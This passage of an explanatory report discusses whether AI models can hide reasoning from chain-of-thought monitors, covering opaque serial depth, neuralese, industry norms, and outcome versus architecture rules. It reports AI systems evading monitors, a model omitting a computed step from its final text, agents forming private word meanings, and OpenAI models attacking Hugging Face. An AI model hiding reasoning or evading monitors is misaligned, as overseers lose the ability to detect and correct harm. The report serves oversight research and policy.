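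If nobody can read those lists, the hidden path runs through all 48 steps. The model's depth is then at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If people can read them, the path ends after each step, and the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the higher figure by about two thirds.)

To check whether the model needed the full lists, the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% at every step and replaced the rest with a uniform background. The model did just as well on tests of programming, maths and science. They then looked at the remaining tokens in its answers to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, so the lists contained mostly guesses about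 the answer.

They also ran monitoring tests, in which another model reads the output to determine, for example, whether a hint in the question influenced the answer. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

But the final text sometimes left out an important step that was visible in the early drafts. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers and only then replaced it.

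Engels and colleagues call their findings reassuring at face value, but caution that future diffusion models may write longer blocks or have less readable intermediate steps. Their monitoring tests also used answers that spanned several blocks. Each finished block is ordinary text that the next one builds on, so the tests may have missed reasoning that stays within one block.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because it passes on more than tokens. They also doubt that tools for interpreting internal numbers can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially in larger models. For this model, the experiments are better evidence than the classification. But researchers can run such experiments only on a finished model, so a company choosing a design before training still needs a rule like NLS depth.

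### When depth misleads

NLS depth can make a harmless model look worrying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because it repeatedly rescales sets of numbers, which Sheffield and colleagues estimate adds 12,200 to its depth. Each round of rescaling works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning. They call the inflated score a flaw in their definition and suggest that companies explain such exceptions.

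A low opaque serial depth can also be misleading. Redwood Research calls the measure an incomplete proxy for how much AI agents can communicate with each other in unreadable form. A thousand agents that exchange internal numbers might have the same depth as one agent that reasons in them, but can do far more computation out of sight.

The most important limitation is that low opaque serial depth forces a model to put long reasoning into tokens but doesn't force it to describe that reasoning honestly or completely. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Neither kind of training would change opaque serial depth. OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

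## Whether a limit on architecture could be agreed and kept

Of the possible limits on architecture, developers have come closest to accepting a requirement that models do their long reasoning in readable text. Ordinary transformers already work this way, so developers give up little by following the rule today. But if latent reasoning (also called neuralese), which a model carries out in its internal numbers, turned out to work much better than reasoning in text, a company that kept the rule would fall behind one that broke it.

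### What the proposals would require

In July 2025 researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called readable reasoning a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity, as Hashim reports, and urged developers to study how to preserve it and to consider monitorability when choosing a design. A company could follow this advice and still choose latent reasoning.

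In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem. All developers might be better off if everyone kept readable designs, but each fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't. How strong an agreement they need depends on the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up by keeping its designs readable. If the tax is small, voluntary promises might be enough. A larger tax might require national law, or an international agreement if companies could move the work abroad. Whatever the size of the tax, they want developers to publish monitorability results and governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance. They also want outside researchers to work on controlling the next generation of designs, in case efforts to preserve today's readable designs fail.

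The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made the idea a recommended norm in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers to "prefer architectures that require CoTs [chains of thought] for serial reasoning". The preference applies only "all else equal", so other considerations may override it, and only until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its written reasoning. The forum's example of a change to turn down is one that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. A change that made the model far more capable would be a harder decision, which the norm leaves to the developer.

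Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is more specific, but it proposes only disclosure. A company would regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes it never releases. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a bad design more cheaply at that stage.

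An outside evaluator would confirm the figures, but might not need to see the design. Interviews with employees could be enough if they also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. The company could protect some of its secrets by giving each depth as a multiple of a published model's depth, with both calculated by the same method. About twice a year, the company would also share its evidence on monitorability with outside experts, who could run their own experiments and publish the results.

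Finally, the company would publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would convince it that such a design was still monitorable, and how it trades monitorability against performance. Redwood Research would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers the company devotes to these designs. A company could build a latent-reasoning model and still comply with all of this, as long as it was open about it.

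*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends giving third parties access to chains of thought and publishing four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclose fewer than four, but each indicator has been reported by at least one leading developer. Disclosing this much is evidently practical, though it would reveal a change of architecture only through its effects.

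### What companies have promised

The first real test of the industry norm came with reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers in a loop. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Kahn, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

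But the forum's norm is much weaker than a red line. Loops can save computing power, so OpenAI could argue that all else was not equal. Even if both sides had agreed on exactly how Astra works, they could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken a commitment.

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Pachocki had a similar worry, but he blamed press coverage. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

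OpenAI says it has worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it states this as an aim, without a maximum depth. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from cases where researchers told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

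Microsoft has gone further with a draft code of conduct that prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026). In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that developers were building models that increasingly reason internally. Scribner notes that Smith did not specify which agents were starting to communicate in neuralese or how common this was.

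### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, gives neuralese a central role. In the story, the leading company gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, which lets it reason for longer without writing its thoughts down (Baronchelli, 2026, *Neuralese in plain English*). People then begin to lose their ability to oversee the model.

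The scenario also explains that companies had not done this already because such a model, like older recurrent networks, has to train one step at a time, which is inefficient on GPUs. It predicts that better techniques will make such models worth training by 2027, but acknowledges that something else might have a similar effect, such as training models to think in an efficient artificial language.

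As of December 2026, no leading model is known to reason in this way. Astra's reported loops happen within the processing of a single token, whereas the scenario's model carries unreadable thoughts from one token to the next. The forecast has therefore not come true, though its date has not yet passed. Pachocki's statement about Astra's limited depth did not reassure Kokotajlo, whom Kahn quotes as replying that there would be a problem "even if OpenAI doesn't go further".

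### Rules about results and rules about designs

Safety researchers disagreed in 2026 about what a binding commitment should require. Some favoured an outcome rule, under which a company could build a model however it liked but could use it, even internally, only if the company's monitors could still catch the model when it tried to do serious harm covertly. Others favoured an architecture rule, under which companies would agree not to train latent-reasoning models.

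An outcome rule is attractive mainly because it leaves room for new solutions. Some researchers expect that people will learn to read a network's internal numbers well enough to replace the chain of thought. A latent-reasoning model would pass if they are right and fail otherwise, so they and those who doubt them could sign the same agreement. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or return to a more readable design. Unlike a rule about architecture, an outcome rule would also cover models that become harder to monitor for other reasons. Pachocki expects monitoring to grow more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

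Google DeepMind's experiments with DiffusionGemma support the case against a depth limit, because the model was no harder to monitor in practice despite its great theoretical depth. A limit could have prevented Google from building a model that turned out to be fairly harmless in this respect. By contrast, OpenAI says Astra's depth is modest, but its monitorability has declined.

Deciding which designs an architecture rule should cover is also hard. Raschka notes that enlarging a model can reduce its need to write out its reasoning, just as adding loops can. A rule that banned loops but allowed any number of ordinary layers would therefore make little sense. A limit on total depth avoids this problem, but companies would have to agree on how to calculate depth and which points count as readable.

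The main argument for an architecture rule is that a company can check a design before it spends money on training. It can apply an outcome rule only once a model exists, when hundreds of people may have worked on it and the company wants to sell it. The results would then depend on judgements made under pressure to approve the model, such as how hard testers should push it to misbehave and whether a new monitoring tool is good enough. Changing the design would mean repeating a very expensive training run, so managers would be tempted to settle for a small adjustment that raised the model's test score.

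Tests of monitorability also check for kinds of bad behaviour that researchers have already thought of, but a chain of thought can reveal things nobody was looking for. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. A model could pass every test and still leave investigators with much less evidence after an unexpected incident.

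The damage might also appear too slowly for an outcome rule to stop it. Suppose the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down doubles every 12 months with ordinary designs and every 8 months with a new one. If both start at the same level, a model with the new design can do 1.4 times as much after a year, a gap researchers could easily attribute to better training. After three years it can do 2.8 times as much, and by then the company may have built its software, chips and research around the new design.

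Supporters of outcome rules reply that it is even harder to stop a project before anyone has evidence against it. If tests show that a design makes a model harder to monitor, safety staff have a much better chance of keeping that design out of the next model. This is a fair point about persuading one company, but it assumes that clear evidence arrives early. A company may also be reluctant to hold a design back for a generation of models when rivals are releasing similar ones.

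A company could combine both kinds of rule by banning the designs with the greatest potential to hide reasoning, such as unreadable memory that persists between conversations, and using monitoring results for everything else. Such a ban is easier to define than a ban on neuralese in general, because these designs have no upper limit on depth. Some supporters of architecture rules would also accept regular disclosure of monitoring results instead of a pass mark. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate the scores, and could report measures too uncertain to use in deciding whether a model may be used.

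Neither kind of rule fully covers communication between agents. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents had to name six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents used ordinary words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. Late in a follow-up experiment, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Each group had given familiar words its own meanings, and no limit on architecture would have prevented this. An outcome rule might catch it, but only if the monitor compared the agents' words with their actions.

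### When breaking the agreement would pay

Suppose two developers agree to avoid latent reasoning, and each expects to earn $50 billion from its next model. If one breaks the agreement, it takes $10 billion of profit from the other. Each latent-reasoning model also costs both companies an average of $4 billion through accidents and lost public trust.

If both companies keep the agreement, each makes a profit of $50 billion. If only one breaks it, that company makes $56 billion and the other makes $36 billion. If both break it, each makes $42 billion. Each company therefore makes $6 billion more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, even though both would make more if they both kept it.

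Inspection can make breaking the agreement unprofitable. Suppose an inspector might discover the model before release, and the company would then have to scrap it and lose $30 billion in wasted training, fines and lost customers. If the chance of discovery is d, breaking the agreement earns the company an average of 6(1 − d) − 30d billion dollars, which is negative once d exceeds one in six. The table shows the chance of discovery needed for different profits and losses.

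| Profit taken from the rival | Chance of discovery needed if the loss is $30 billion | Chance needed if the loss is $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 17% | 9% |
| $20 billion | 35% | 21% |
| $40 billion | 55% | 38% |

Weak inspection would be enough if the advantage were small, and neither company would have a reason to cheat if the advantage were below $4 billion. For a large advantage, the inspector would have to catch more than half of all violations or impose a much bigger loss.

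Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The published gains from latent reasoning in single models are modest so far and come from small models. Agents may gain more by exchanging internal numbers. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. In an informal survey of people who work on technical AI safety, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time of AGI, though respondents disagreed enormously. A tenfold advantage would probably defeat any voluntary agreement.

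Anyone can inspect the architecture of an open-weight model, so a violation of the limit would be obvious on release. For closed models, outsiders rely on what the company and its employees disclose. The reports about Astra came from an anonymous source before the model was released, which suggests that secrecy is far from perfect. But a leak is less useful than an inspection because outsiders can't check its details.

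The loss a company faces if caught may be the weakest part of a voluntary agreement. A company that breaks an industry norm mainly risks its reputation, and the damage shrinks once competitors do the same. In the example with $10 billion at stake, if the loss fell from $30 billion to $5 billion, the chance of discovery needed to deter a violation would rise from 17% to 55%. Even a small first violation therefore matters as a precedent, and a false rumour of a violation could also do harm.

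An agreement that fails after a few years could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Companies would have accumulated much more computing power by then and could suddenly apply it to designs they had avoided, so capabilities might jump just as monitoring got worse. On the other hand, the delay would give researchers time to learn how to read a network's internal numbers, and whether it helps depends largely on how well they use that time.

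### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' architecture but does not restrict it. The documentation must also include the number of weights and the main design choices, with the reasons for them. Developers must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the design. A voluntary code of practice for these models mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure.

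No US federal law limits which architectures a developer may use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, but Congress has not passed it.

*Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft is urging Congress to restrict AI systems from reasoning and communicating in numbers, or "neuralese", without meaningful human oversight. The headline describes this as a ban, but the qualification about oversight makes it closer to an outcome rule. Baronchelli similarly reports that Microsoft wants monitorability to be a condition for giving agents more autonomy in research and development. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists the company's five requests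 to Congress, the first of which is for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft therefore proposes a stricter rule for its own models than it seems to want in law.

The EU's documentation duty could help with inspection, because officials can already ask how a model works. They would still need a way to check the answer and a legal limit to compare it with. The duty also does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so it misses many of the prototypes that Redwood Research wants companies to report.
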